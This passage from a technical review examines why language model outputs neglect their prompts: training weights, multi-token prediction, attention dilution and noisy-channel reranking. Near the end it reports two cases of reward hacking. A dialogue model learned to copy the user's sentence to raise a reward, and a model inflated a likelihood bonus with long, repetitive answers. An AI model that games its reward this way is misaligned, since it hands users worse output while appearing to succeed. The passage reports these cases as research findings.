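w_i = λ + (1 − λ) N s_i / Σ s_j

In the main experiments, λ was 0.75, so every token kept at least three-quarters of its normal weight. Sparse weighting gives the highest-scoring fraction κ of tokens a weight of 1/κ each and the rest a weight of zero. The short-context prediction came either from a frozen copy of the original model or from the model being trained, given a shortened context.

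Helm and colleagues used these weights to extend Llama-3 8B from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens of context, training it on books. They also tested it on MMLU, a set of exam questions with short prompts, to check for damage to its other abilities:

| Weighting | Short-context prediction from | LongBench | RULER | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | – | 44.37 | 89.87 | 63.44 |
| Sparse, κ = 0.2 | Model in training | 46.48 | 90.42 | 60.24 |
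| Dense | Model in training | 45.09 | 90.07 | 62.92 |
| Sparse, κ = 0.4 | Frozen copy | 45.09 | 90.37 | 63.73 |
| Dense | Frozen copy | 43.89 | 90.34 | 63.08 |

The gains are at most about two points. The version with the best long-context scores also lost three points on MMLU. Its short and long contexts are identical for the first 8,000 tokens of each sequence, so those tokens score zero and the model never trains on them. A frozen copy avoids this because its predictions differ from those of the model being trained, even with the same context. The frozen scorer could also be much smaller, with 1 billion parameters, but it worked poorly when Helm and colleagues extended another model's context sixteenfold.

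Helm and colleagues found that concentrating training on tokens that already benefit from distant text is not enough, which counts against the simplest version of the gradient argument. With the frozen copy and κ = 0.4, they replaced the absolute difference with a score that selected only tokens that the long-context model predicted better. LongBench fell to 43.79, RULER to 85.26 and MMLU to 59.27, all worse than with equal weights. They explain that many of the selected tokens gained only slightly from the longer context, while tokens that the model had yet to learn were left out.

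These experiments are also only indirect evidence about prompt neglect, because in them "distant" means more than 4,096 or 8,192 tokens back. An average premise and story from WritingPrompts would fit within the short context, so neither method would give extra weight to the words that depend on the premise. The formulas could instead compare the full prediction with one made without the prompt, but neither group tested this.

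### Predicting more than the next token

Another approach is to make the nearby text less useful for the training task. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts the next k tokens at every position, using only the prompt and the output so far:

L = −(1/T) Σ_t (1/k) Σ_m ln p_m(y_{t+m} | x, y_≤t), with m running from 1 to k

Each p_m has its own output layer, but the model still writes one token at a time, using only the first output layer. In the path-star example, the model now has to predict both 5 and 1 when the output so far is just 7. A single lookup can't supply the 1, because the model has not yet received the 5.

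*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares next-token and multi-token training on graphs with two arms of five nodes. Next-token training stayed at 50 per cent accuracy regardless of the amount of data. Training to predict two tokens at a time reached 100 per cent accuracy with 500,000 examples.

They then used binary trees, where the path branches at every intermediate node, so the previous node no longer determines the next one. Without the shortcut, next-token training improved as they added data or parameters, which supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis. But multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so it must do more than block the shortcut.

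Huang and colleagues explain the rest with a proof about a simplified two-layer transformer and a graph with two arms of three nodes. The prompt ends with the goal followed by the start node. To solve the task, the first layer has to attend to the goal, one position back, and the second layer has to find the edge that leads to it. At the start of training, the second layer spreads its attention evenly. The next-token gradient lowers the first layer's attention to the goal, because the correct answer is never at that position. The gradient from predicting the second token, which is the goal itself, raises that attention. So, at least in this very small model, a gradient can lower the loss in the short term while moving the model away from the solution.

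Gains on other planning tasks vary. On puzzles that involve finding true-or-false values to satisfy a set of logical conditions, Huang and colleagues raised accuracy from 10.4 to 87.5 per cent by predicting seven tokens at a time. On Countdown, where the goal is to reach a target number using arithmetic, the same change raised accuracy only from 60.3 to 64.9 per cent. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), two-token prediction beat next-token prediction by about 1 to 6 percentage points on Blocksworld, a classic test of planning valid sequences of actions.

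Training models to predict extra tokens helps much less with ordinary language. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Average accuracy on eight language tests was 58.8 per cent with next-token training and 58.7 per cent when the models also learned to predict one or two extra tokens. Predicting the extra tokens raised perplexity from 10.5 to about 11. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word, accuracy was 42.1 per cent with next-token training, 41.3 with one extra token and 43.4 with two. The paper's own method, which trains the model to predict its next internal vector, reached 43.9 per cent at best.

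In *Context-level Language Modeling by Learning Predictive Context Embeddings*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a component that predicts a summary vector for the next four tokens and passes it to the rest of the network. They trained models of several sizes on 300 billion tokens. The component lowered perplexity on one version of LAMBADA from 142 to 71 in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters, but only from 6.09 to 6.06 in the largest, which had 1.4 billion. In another family of models, it still improved average perplexity substantially at 1.5 billion parameters, even against a baseline with extra layers.

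None of these language experiments measured how much the output depends on a prompt. A horizon of a few tokens may also be too short to matter for a story, because the sentence about the father helps predict the next several words as well as the next one.

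## How attention to the prompt thins out as the output grows

Besides training, attention dilution may also cause an output to drift from its prompt. Attention dilution means that the prompt's share of attention falls as a decoder-only model's output grows.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose the prompt has N tokens and the output so far has i tokens. If a head gives every token the same score, the prompt's share of its attention is

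N / (N + i)

With 100 prompt tokens and 900 output tokens, the share is 10 per cent. But heads rarely score all tokens equally. If each prompt token scores b higher than each output token, softmax makes its weight e^b times as large, and the prompt's share becomes

N e^b / (N e^b + i)

An advantage of 2 makes each prompt token count about 7.4 times as much as an output token, which brings the share back up to 45 per cent. To hold half of the attention, the prompt needs an advantage of ln(i/N), or about 2.2. This required advantage grows slowly, by about 2.3 whenever the output becomes ten times as long. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the figures are:

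| Output tokens | Share with equal scores | Share with an advantage of 2 | Advantage needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 88% | 0 |
| 900 | 10% | 45% | 2.2 |
| 9,900 | 1% | 7% | 4.6 |
| 99,900 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.9 |

Learned scores can therefore offset dilution. A fixed score advantage only delays it, but the delay can be very long. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* proves that no token's weight can exceed e^Δ / (N + i), where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores at that step. In an untrained model with 160 million parameters, Δ was typically about 2. After training, it was 17 or 18 in the early layers and larger in the deep ones. Since e^17 is about 24 million, this limit allows a trained model to keep nearly all its attention on the prompt for any output that fits in its context window.

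Real attention heads depart from equal division. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) measures attention to a repeated block of text as the block grows. In three models that predict the next token, attention per token fell more slowly than it would under equal division, because the block's total attention rose. In ModernBERT-large, which learns by filling in hidden words, attention per token fell at about the rate expected under equal division. However, the experiment lengthened the block itself, whereas a prompt stays the same length while the text after it grows.

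### A theorem about sensitivity to the source

Fu and colleagues tried to prove that dilution makes a decoder-only model less sensitive to its source text than an encoder-decoder, whose cross-attention covers only the source. Write x_j for the vector at source position j and z_i for the attention output at step i of the generated text. They define sensitivity as the norm of the matrix of derivatives:

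S_ij = ‖∂z_i / ∂x_j‖

It measures how strongly a small change in the source vector can change the output vector. Their theorem gives an upper bound for each design, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ²:

cross-attention: S_ij ≤ C (1/N + √ln(1/δ))

shared attention: S_ij ≤ C (1/(N + i) + √ln(1/δ))

Here C is a constant. Only the second bound falls as the output grows, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the source loses influence in decoder-only models.

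The proof first shows that the sensitivity is at most C times the attention weight on position j. It then assumes that all positions are equally likely to receive attention, so the expected weight is 1/N or 1/(N + i), and adds a margin for how far the actual weight may exceed its expected value. This assumption amounts to the equal-scores case above, so the theorem assumes dilution and doesn't show that it occurs in trained models. The theorem also compares only upper bounds, and the quantity with the lower upper bound isn't necessarily smaller.

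Another problem is that both bounds contain the same square-root term. With 100 source tokens, 900 output tokens and 95 per cent confidence, that term is 1.224, while the terms that differ are 0.01 and 0.001. The bounds are therefore 1.234C and 1.225C, a difference of less than 1 per cent. Both are also weaker than the bound of C, which always holds because no attention weight can exceed one.

Markov's inequality would repair this part of the argument. It implies that a non-negative quantity exceeds 20 times its expected value at most 5 per cent of the time. At the same confidence, the bounds would be 0.2C and 0.02C, which differ by a factor of ten. They would still depend on the assumption of equal attention.

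Fu and colleagues' numerical test is more informative than the theorem. They added small random changes to the source vectors and measured how much the attention output changed at each step. In the decoder-only model, the effect shrank as the generated text grew longer.

### PALM

The Partial Attention Language Model (PALM) is designed to maintain attention to the source as the output grows. It adds another attention operation to every layer of a decoder-only model, and this operation covers only the source, so output tokens take none of its attention. PALM also lets every source token attend to the whole source, restarts the position numbers at the first output token, and marks each token as source or output.

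Fu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on translation, on summarising XSum news articles, and on turning structured facts into text. BLEU, like ROUGE, measures how much wording an output shares with a human reference:

| Task | Measure | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only | PALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 13 directions | BLEU | 31.9 | 30.5 | 31.9 |
| XSum summaries | ROUGE-1 | 28.4 | 27.9 | 31.7 |
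| XSum summaries | ROUGE-2 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| Facts to text, WebNLG | BLEU | 61.6 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| Facts to text, E2E | BLEU | 59.7 | 60.4 | 65.7 |
| Facts to text, WITA | BLEU | 42.7 | 38.2 | 43.7 |

PALM beat the ordinary decoder-only model on every task, but it is less clear that it did so by preventing dilution. In translation, adding only the source attention raised the average score from 30.5 to 31.6. Letting source tokens attend to the whole source instead raised it almost as much, to 31.4, though that change does nothing to prevent dilution. The source attention also increased the number of parameters from 29.3 million to 35.6 million, which may account for some of its benefit.

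These tasks also allow little dilution. The translations averaged only about 21 tokens, so a source of similar length still made up about half of all positions at the end. Dilution should be even weaker on XSum, where the articles are much longer than the summaries. After a 25-token summary of a 400-token article, the article still makes up 94 per cent of the positions. Yet Fu and colleagues attribute the decoder-only model's lower ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores on XSum to dilution, and they give this same difference in length as the reason.

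Their analysis by position in the output fits the theory better. The decoder-only model's words were slightly more accurate than the encoder-decoder's near the start of the output and less accurate later. The decoder-only model also had the highest share of words without support in the source, especially after position 50, and adding source attention lowered that share. But the differences were modest, with the share between about 5 and 7 per cent for all the models. Few of the translations can have been longer than 50 tokens.

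### Measured attention in longer outputs

Dilution increases as the output gets longer. In *LaPA²*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied methods that steer a model with a short prefix, such as "A positive text:". After GPT-2 Medium had written t tokens, its total attention to the prefix closely followed C/(t + D), where C and D are constants, which is the shape that equal attention scores would produce.

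The prefix also had less influence on the text as the output grew. One method's 512-token outputs scored 92.5 per cent for the requested sentiment in their first halves and 74.9 per cent in their second halves. In 256-token outputs, however, the scores were 94.3 and 91.8 per cent. If D is 20, the curve has already fallen by about 90 per cent midway through the second half of a 256-token output. The model's attention to the prefix therefore seems to have mostly faded well before the prefix lost much of its influence on sentiment.

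*Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (2024) found a similar fall in attention to the user's prompt when models write code. It also found that incorrect programs were longer on average than correct ones for tasks of the same difficulty level. Dilution could explain this, but longer programs also offer more opportunities for mistakes, and tasks within one level can still differ in difficulty.

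The broadest recent measurements come from models that describe images. The language model receives the image as a series of vectors before the text, so the image has the same role as a prompt. *IKOD* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) measured attention to the image in eight open-weight models, using 500 images and averaging over all layers and heads. Between the first and last twentieth of the description, average attention to the image fell by 53 to 80 per cent in seven of the models and by 26 per cent in the eighth, InstructBLIP. In the three models the paper shows in detail, attention to the image fell in more than 90 per cent of heads.

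They attribute the decline to the growing text, but length alone does not explain the measurements well. InstructBLIP represents an image with only 32 vectors, while LLaVA-1.5 uses 576. If each model also had 50 tokens of other input, wrote a 120-token description and gave every token the same attention score, the image's share would fall by about 59 per cent in InstructBLIP and 16 per cent in LLaVA-1.5. The measured fall was instead smallest in InstructBLIP and at least 53 per cent in LLaVA-1.5. The scores must therefore have changed too, probably because the models rely more on their own sentences as these accumulate. Such changes are possible because the query changes with every word, and softmax guarantees dilution only for a fixed query.

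Objects that were not in the image tended to appear later in a description than real ones, by 5 to 22 per cent of its length. The models' attention to the image was also lower when they mentioned these objects, but only by 0.1 to 9.7 per cent. The bottom of that range is practically zero, so low attention to the image is at best a weak sign of an invented object.

### Distance and position in the text

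A prompt can also lose attention because it is far away, even if few tokens compete with it. Many current models encode position by rotating each query and key through angles that depend on its place in the text, a method called rotary position embedding. The score between two tokens at a distance of s then has the form

score = Σ r_m cos(θ_m s + φ_m), summed over pairs of vector entries m

The frequencies θ_m are fixed, while r_m and φ_m depend on the two vectors. In *Seeing Far and Clearly*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that such scores tend to fall with distance and that this weakens attention to an image as the text grows. They distinguish this positional decay from "attention collapse", in which punctuation, image backgrounds and other uninformative tokens receive very large weights.

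Positional decay depends on the distance to the prompt, while dilution depends on the number of tokens competing for attention. If we could increase the distance by 1,000 positions without adding any tokens, only positional decay could reduce the prompt's share of attention. In ordinary generation, distance and token count increase together, so we can't tell from a decline in the prompt's share alone how much each effect contributes.

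The decline need not be steady, because the sum of waves in the formula can rise again. In the first layer of a small Qwen2.5 model, *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* found that attention to the prompt followed the 1/t dilution curve on average over 2,048 tokens, but swung about 30 per cent above and below it. The swings probably come from the position encoding, although the paper does not trace them to particular frequencies.

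A passage's position in the input also affects how well a model uses it. In *Lost in the Middle*, models answered questions from 10, 20 or 30 short documents, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was usually highest when that document came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20 per cent, and at its worst it was below the 56.1 per cent it scored with no documents at all. With only the right document, it scored 88.3 per cent.

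Dilution cannot explain this curve, because the number of documents stayed the same while the answer's position in the input changed, and with equal scores each position would receive the same attention. The model's answers were also short, so the output hardly grew. Positional decay alone doesn't explain the curve either, since the first document was the furthest away but among the easiest to use. If a premise at the very start of the input has the same advantage, that would partly protect it from both dilution and decay.

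The U-shape also varied between models and tasks. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at looking up a value in a long list, wherever the value was placed. Encoder-decoder models were fairly robust to position on inputs up to the length used in their training, but showed a U-shape on longer ones. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the effect in them is weak evidence about current models.

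### Why attention share is not influence

Even an accurate measurement of attention to the prompt does not show how much the prompt affects the output. An attention head multiplies each token's weight by that token's value vector, so a large weight on an uninformative value contributes little. Trained models often put a large weight on the first token of the input, which is called an attention sink. If that token belongs to the prompt, it inflates the prompt's share of attention without adding information about the prompt's instructions.

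Attention share can also understate the prompt's influence, because prompt information can reach a prediction through output tokens that attended to the prompt at an earlier layer. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* calls this "relay".

The paper measures relay by comparing the model's internal vectors along the same continuation after two different prompts, then separating the direct and relayed contributions to the difference. Late in the text, relay made up 73 to 97 per cent of the squared difference beyond the first layer in an untrained model, and 41 to 56 per cent in the trained model. The trained model's figures are rough because the direct and relayed contributions partly cancel.

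Attention in the untrained model is nearly uniform, so the prompt's share shrinks almost exactly as the equal-scores formula predicts. Yet at the fitted rates, about 22 per cent of the difference at 16 tokens remains at 1,024 tokens in the last measured layer of the untrained model, compared with about 6 per cent in the trained one. Training made the prompt's influence fade faster. The first change was a weakening of relay, which happened before attention sinks appeared, so sinks did not start the faster fading.

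Another experiment separated dilution from explaining away more directly by replacing the continuation with Wikipedia sentences in random order. The number of competing tokens and the equal-score dilution stayed the same, but the prompt's influence faded more slowly in the deep layers of the trained models. In the last layer of a model with 1 billion parameters, the remaining difference after a one-word change to the prompt rose from about 8 to 14 per cent. The untrained model showed no such change.

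Attention to the prompt may thin out because coherent text gives the deep layers useful recent material, which displaces the prompt. That would be explaining away inside the network, and token counts alone could not produce it. The paper suggests this mechanism but does not test it. The effect was also much smaller in a Qwen2.5 model.

The opposite can happen in translation, where a model attends fully to its source and still ignores its meaning. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) examined 3,414 German-to-English translations from an encoder-decoder, in which the output cannot dilute attention to the source. The model had invented content or repeated itself in 324 of them. In these, attention was more concentrated on particular source words than in correct translations, and it moved less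 from one step to the next. In the worst cases, the model put its highest weight on the same source position at nearly every step.

Unfaithful summaries were harder to detect. A detector based on the same kind of attention measurements reached a balanced accuracy of about 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 70 to 74 per cent for a model trained to check facts. Onyshchuk and colleagues explain that a summariser can attend to the right words and still misstate them.

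### Changing the weights

Since attention weights can mislead in both directions, the stronger test is to change them and see whether the output changes.

Dong, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *On-the-Fly Attention Modulation for Neural Generation*, did this with GPT-2 Large, without retraining it for the change. They add a term to each attention score before the softmax:

weight = softmax of (q · k / √d + f)

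For stories, f is one divided by the average attention a sentence received at the previous step, so sentences that received less attention gain weight. The model continued five-sentence openings with five more sentences, using greedy decoding. Exact repetition of the previous sentence fell from 35.4 to 17.5 per cent, and the number of different tokens across all the stories rose by about a third. The share of generated tokens that also appeared in the opening rose from 50.5 to 55.8 per cent. This suggests that the model used the prompt somewhat more closely, although shared wording is a crude measure of relevance.

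On a task that requires a sentence using several given words, they instead boosted attention to the words that the model had not yet used. The share of words it used rose from 76.5 to 79.2 per cent. Before the intervention, the model's peak attention had been 15 per cent higher for words it used than for words it left out. That difference could simply reflect the act of copying a word, so the improvement after the intervention, though small, is better evidence that attention mattered.

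Later methods aim specifically at dilution. In LaPA², Yang and colleagues add c ln(l/N) to the score of every prefix token, where l is the total length of the text, N is the length of the prefix and c is a chosen constant. With equal scores and c = 1, the prefix's share of attention approaches one half as the text grows. With c = 0.5, the share still falls, but more slowly than without the added term. A prefix of 100 tokens in a text of 1,000 would have 26 per cent of the attention instead of 10 per cent. LaPA² improved control in long outputs for six steering methods and models of up to 13 billion parameters.

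*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* tests almost the same correction and adds a control. The control, or placebo, gives an equal boost to a stretch of text of the same length at the start of the continuation. The table shows how much of the difference between two prompts at 16 tokens would remain at 1,024 tokens, at the fitted rates for a trained model with 160 million parameters:

| Strength | Remaining, prompt boost | Change in perplexity | Remaining, placebo | Change in perplexity |
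|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | – | 7% | – |
| 0.5 | 14% | +2.6% | 7% | +1.3% |
| 1 | 35% | +16.1% | 11% | +10.3% |

The prompt boost preserved far more of the difference than the placebo did, so attention to the prompt does affect how long its trace lasts. Perplexity rose because the continuations had nothing to do with the prompts, so extra attention to the prompts made the predictions worse. Stronger corrections, fitted to each head separately, stopped the fading completely but raised perplexity by at least 140 per cent.

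The correction can also change what a model writes. A Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters wrote 2,048 tokens after being told to answer only in French. Without the boost, 31 per cent of its outputs were entirely in French; with the boost at half strength, 94 per cent were. In a model three times as large, the figure rose from 84 per cent to between 94 and 100. But a constant boost of the same average size worked just as well there, and the model echoed the instruction less. The benefit came from more attention to the instruction, not from matching the boost to the length of the text. This weakens the case that dilution over time caused the failures.

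Scalable-Softmax, an attention design from 2025, instead multiplies every score by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. This helps prompt tokens only if they already score higher than the rest, in which case their advantage grows at the rate needed to offset dilution. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* predicts that such designs will keep prompt information longer, but does not test any of them.

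IKOD, an image-description method by Yang and colleagues, reduces the number of text entries the model attends to without changing the image's attention scores. At each step, it copies the keys and values that the model has stored for the text and merges neighbouring entries by averaging them, which leaves about 40 per cent as many. The image's entries stay intact, so its share of attention must rise for any given query. The method then adds the prediction from this shortened copy to the ordinary prediction, which preserves details of wording that the averaging blurs.

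Across the eight models, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 10.1 to 8.0 per cent, even though the descriptions became longer. Using only the prediction from the shortened copy reduced it to 8.5 per cent, so combining two predictions does not explain all of the improvement. Merging only the text of the instruction left the rate at 10.3 per cent, while merging only what the model had written reduced it to 7.9 per cent. In these models, then, the output so far competed with the image, rather than the instruction. The method can also suppress correct content. One model mentioned 59.7 per cent of the objects in its images, down from 65.7 per cent.

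## Scoring an output by how well it predicts the prompt

Another remedy is to rank a model's outputs by how easy it would be to guess the prompt from each one. Unlike boosting attention to the prompt, this doesn't change how the model computes its predictions. Nobody who read only the story about a father's visit would guess that its premise was about the queen of England, so this method would rank that story low.

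### The two terms of Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule links the probability of an output given its prompt to the probability of the prompt given the output:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

All candidate outputs answer the same prompt, so p(x) doesn't affect their ranking:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y)

Yu traces the name "noisy channel" to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. A sender's message y passes through a noisy channel and arrives as a distorted text x, and the receiver must recover the original. The model of p(x | y) is therefore called the channel model, and the usual model of p(y | x) is called the direct model. The term p(y) comes from an ordinary language model that never receives the prompt. Researchers train the channel model on the usual pairs with input and output swapped. They can train the language model on outputs alone, which are often far more plentiful than pairs.

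Take the earlier system with 100 equally frequent prompts, where people give the specific reply 60 per cent of the time and the stock reply 40 per cent. Suppose the direct model's prediction is an even mixture of the correct one and the prompt-free one. It then prefers the stock reply, but an accurate channel model and language model reverse the order:

| Reply | Direct model | p(x \| y) | p(y) | p(x \| y) p(y) |
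|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Specific | 0.303 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Dividing the last column by p(x), which is 0.01, gives 0.4 and 0.6, the correct probabilities.

Noisy-channel scoring can also suffer from explaining away, because the channel model predicts each word of the prompt from both the output and the prompt's earlier words, and those earlier words may displace the output. Yu and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the method avoids explaining away because an output has to account for the input. If the channel model's prediction is also an even mixture, p(x | y) for the specific reply falls to 0.505 and the product to 0.00303, so the stock reply again scores higher, by the same ratio as under the direct model.

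Bayes' rule alone therefore does not fix the problem. The method helps if the channel model neglects its input less than the direct model does, or if the system gives the channel term extra weight. In this example, raising p(x | y) to the power 1.1 is enough to rank the specific reply first again.

### Searching with a channel model

Scoring a finished output this way is simple, but using the score while writing the output takes a lot of computation. One run of the direct model gives a probability for every possible next token. The channel model needs a separate run for each candidate token, because each one changes the text it conditions on. A standard encoder-decoder is also designed to condition on complete text, but the output is still incomplete during the search.

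Yu and colleagues therefore used a recurrent network that alternates between reading a little more of one text and writing a little more of the other, so it can score part of the input against part of the output. To avoid trying the whole vocabulary, the direct model proposes the 20 most promising partial outputs at each stage. The system rescores these and keeps the best 10. The full score is

λ₁ ln p(y | x) + λ₂ ln p(x | y) + λ₃ ln p(y) + λ₄ |y|

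where |y| is the length of the output. The last term corrects a tendency towards outputs that are too short or too long. Yu and colleagues tuned the four weights on held-out data.

### Headlines from one million and 3.8 million pairs

Their main test was to produce a news article's headline from its first sentence. These are the ROUGE-1 scores on 2,000 test pairs:

| Models in the score | 1 million training pairs | 3.8 million training pairs |
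|---|---|---|
| Direct | 31.25 | 33.82 |
| Direct and language model | 31.25 | 33.82 |
| Channel and language model | 31.96 | 34.12 |
| All three | 33.18 | 34.41 |

Adding only a language model to the direct model gave no gain, and results got worse as the language model's weight increased. The improvement with all three models therefore depended on the channel model. It did not depend on extra data, because the language model used for the 33.18 score had trained only on the headlines in the one million pairs. Training it on all 3.8 million headlines raised the score by just 0.03.

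With more pairs, the full combination's advantage over the direct model shrank from 1.93 points to 0.59. On ROUGE-2, the channel and language models without the direct model scored 16.41, slightly below the direct model's 16.66. The result fits better with a shortfall in learning that more data reduces than with neglect of the input being unavoidable in left-to-right prediction. If it were unavoidable, more examples of the same kind should not have helped the direct model catch up. But the advantage could also have shrunk because combining any two imperfect models tends to help more when each is less accurate. Yu and colleagues did not test a combination of two direct models to check this.

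Human judges also preferred the noisy-channel headlines, by 212 to 135, and rated the two equally good or equally bad in another 294 cases. Some of the direct model's faults were omissions. Given a sentence about European help for Indonesia "in coping with the spread of avian influenza", it produced a headline about cooperation "in avian flu", while the noisy-channel headline kept "coping with". This is a much milder fault than a story on the wrong subject, but the channel score penalises both because words from the prompt are harder to predict when the output leaves out their content.

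On Chinese-to-English translation, with only 184,000 training pairs, BLEU rose from 23.33 for the direct model to 26.44 for the full combination. That gain overstates the method's advantage, because the direct model reads its input strictly from left to right, which suits languages with similar word order. A standard encoder-decoder with attention scored 25.27. The channel model also could not replace the direct model on every task. In German noun inflection, the channel and language models together reached 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for the direct model alone and 91 per cent for all three.

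### Transformer channel models

Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the special network with an ordinary transformer. They trained it on complete sentence pairs and found that it could still score a whole source sentence against an unfinished translation. They also tested the combination of two direct models that was missing from the earlier work. In the following BLEU scores, each system chose from 50 translations that the direct model had proposed:

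| Models in the score | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 34.5 | 28.4 | 24.4 |
| Two direct models | 35.5 | 29.0 | 25.2 |
| Direct and channel | 35.1 | 28.3 | 24.8 |
| Direct and language model | 36.0 | 29.4 | 24.9 |
| All three | 37.7 | 30.5 | 25.6 |

In all three columns, adding a second direct model helped more than adding a channel model. If the direct transformer had been making far too little use of its source, the channel model should have helped more. The channel model's benefit appears mainly when the language model is also used. From German to English, it added 0.6 points to the direct model alone but 1.7 points to the direct model combined with the language model.

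The likely reason is the explaining away "by the language model" that Bhosale and colleagues describe, which the channel model counteracts by giving lower scores to translations that don't match the source. So the experiment supports noisy-channel scoring as a way to use a strong language model safely, but gives only weak evidence that direct transformers neglect their input. Unlike in Yu and colleagues' main test, the language model also helped without a channel model, perhaps because it had trained on much more text (193 million sentences for English).

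Reranking can only choose among the candidates it receives, so it can't help if none of them reflects the prompt. When Yee and colleagues lengthened the list from 5 candidates to 100, the full combination improved from 40.8 to 43.2 BLEU on their development set, while the direct model stayed at about 39.

Using the channel model during the search gives it more influence over the candidates, but it must then score unfinished translations. Yee and colleagues found that the channel model improved more than the other models when given more of the translation. The search is also slow. With five partial translations and ten possible extensions of each, the channel model must run 50 times per step.

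Bhosale and colleagues timed translation on one test set. The direct model took 20 seconds and the full search took 550. They reduced the search time to 56 seconds by shrinking the channel model from 283 million parameters to 2.7 million, scoring three extensions instead of ten, and computing probabilities only for words in the source and a few hundred common ones. BLEU fell only from 40.5 to 40.2. An ensemble of three direct models took 59 seconds and scored 39.5.

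The tiny channel model translated very poorly, scoring 10 BLEU on the development set against 38 for the full-sized one. Yet adding it to the direct and language models gained 0.5 points, compared with 0.8 for the full-sized model. Bhosale and colleagues take this as support for their view that the channel model helps mainly by giving low scores to unrelated outputs, which is much easier than translating. Source words that are easy to guess from their neighbours also have little effect on how candidates rank, because they add about the same amount to every candidate's score.

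### Pointwise mutual information and generic replies

Dialogue researchers turned to reverse scoring because their systems kept giving replies such as "I don't know". *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) observes that this reply is probable after most questions, but that the original question is hard to guess from it because it could follow anything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures this link between a particular prompt and a particular reply:

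PMI(x, y) = ln [p(y | x) / p(y)] = ln [p(x | y) / p(x)]

The average PMI over prompts and replies is their mutual information. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses this average to measure how well a model captures the association between prompts and replies. In the example with 100 prompts, the stock reply has a PMI of ln(0.4/0.4), or zero, and the specific reply has one of ln(0.6/0.006), or 4.6 nats.

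Ranking by PMI alone would favour odd replies, since a very improbable text needs only a slight connection to the prompt to score well. The maximum-mutual-information objectives therefore use a weight λ between 0 and 1:

subtraction form: ln p(y | x) − λ ln p(y)

reverse form: (1 − λ) ln p(y | x) + λ ln p(x | y)

By Bayes' rule, ln p(x | y) equals ln p(y | x) + ln p(x) − ln p(y). Substituting this into the reverse form gives

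ln p(y | x) − λ ln p(y) + λ ln p(x)

The last term is the same for every reply, so the two forms rank replies identically if the probabilities are exact. In practice the rankings differ, because separate networks estimate p(y) and p(x | y) and make different errors. The reverse form works best on complete replies. A system can apply the subtraction form at every token, which is the basis of contrastive decoding.

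Noisy-channel scoring multiplies by p(y), whereas the mutual-information objectives in effect divide by a power of it. With equal weights and exact models, noisy-channel scoring reproduces p(y | x), the distribution of people's actual replies. The mutual-information objectives are designed to depart from that distribution.

Suppose people gave the stock reply 60 per cent of the time and the specific reply 40 per cent. A perfect direct model would rank the stock reply first, and so would exact noisy-channel scoring. A model can therefore produce generic replies even when it makes full use of its prompt, because people often write such replies and the decoding method picks the most probable text. With λ at just 0.1, the subtraction form scores the stock reply at −0.46 and the specific one at −0.36, so it ranks the specific reply first.

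In dialogue experiments on two collections of conversations, the mutual-information objectives produced more varied replies, with higher BLEU scores and better human ratings. This is good evidence that the objectives improve replies, but we would expect the same results whether the original model neglected its prompt or merely imitated the data.

### A reward for copying the prompt

The easiest way to make a prompt predictable is to repeat it. *DialoGPT* (2019) describes a transformer-based dialogue model that sampled several replies and ranked them by p(x | y). Its developers also tried using p(x | y) as a reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that score highly. The reward rose steadily, but the model often just repeated the user's sentence.

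They had not seen this collapse in recurrent networks and suspect that the transformer's greater capacity made it more likely. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) had earlier used a reverse model to guide training towards relevant replies. Reranking is less prone to this problem, because a direct model rarely proposes a plain copy of the prompt and the p(y | x) term penalises such copies.

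The direct term also needs another term to balance it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) rewarded a model for meeting requirements that a program could check, and added a bonus for the average probability of the response's tokens given the request. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average and became highly repetitive, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Repetition makes the next token easy to predict, so the bonus rose even as the answers got worse.

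### Reverse scoring with large language models

A large language model can serve as its own channel model. In *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) placed the reply before the question and used an ordinary model to score the question. They also trained a model on text in reverse order, so that it predicts each token from the ones that follow it.

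For each of 805 questions, they chose one of 16 replies from Gemini Pro 1.0, a Google model. A GPT-4 model then compared the chosen reply with one of its own. The win rates, adjusted for the length of the replies, were:

| How the reply was chosen | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reply, no choice | 24.4% |
| p(y \| x) from Gemini itself | 27.1% |
| p(y \| x) from a separate ordinary model | 24.3% |
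| p(x \| y) from an ordinary model | 29.2% |
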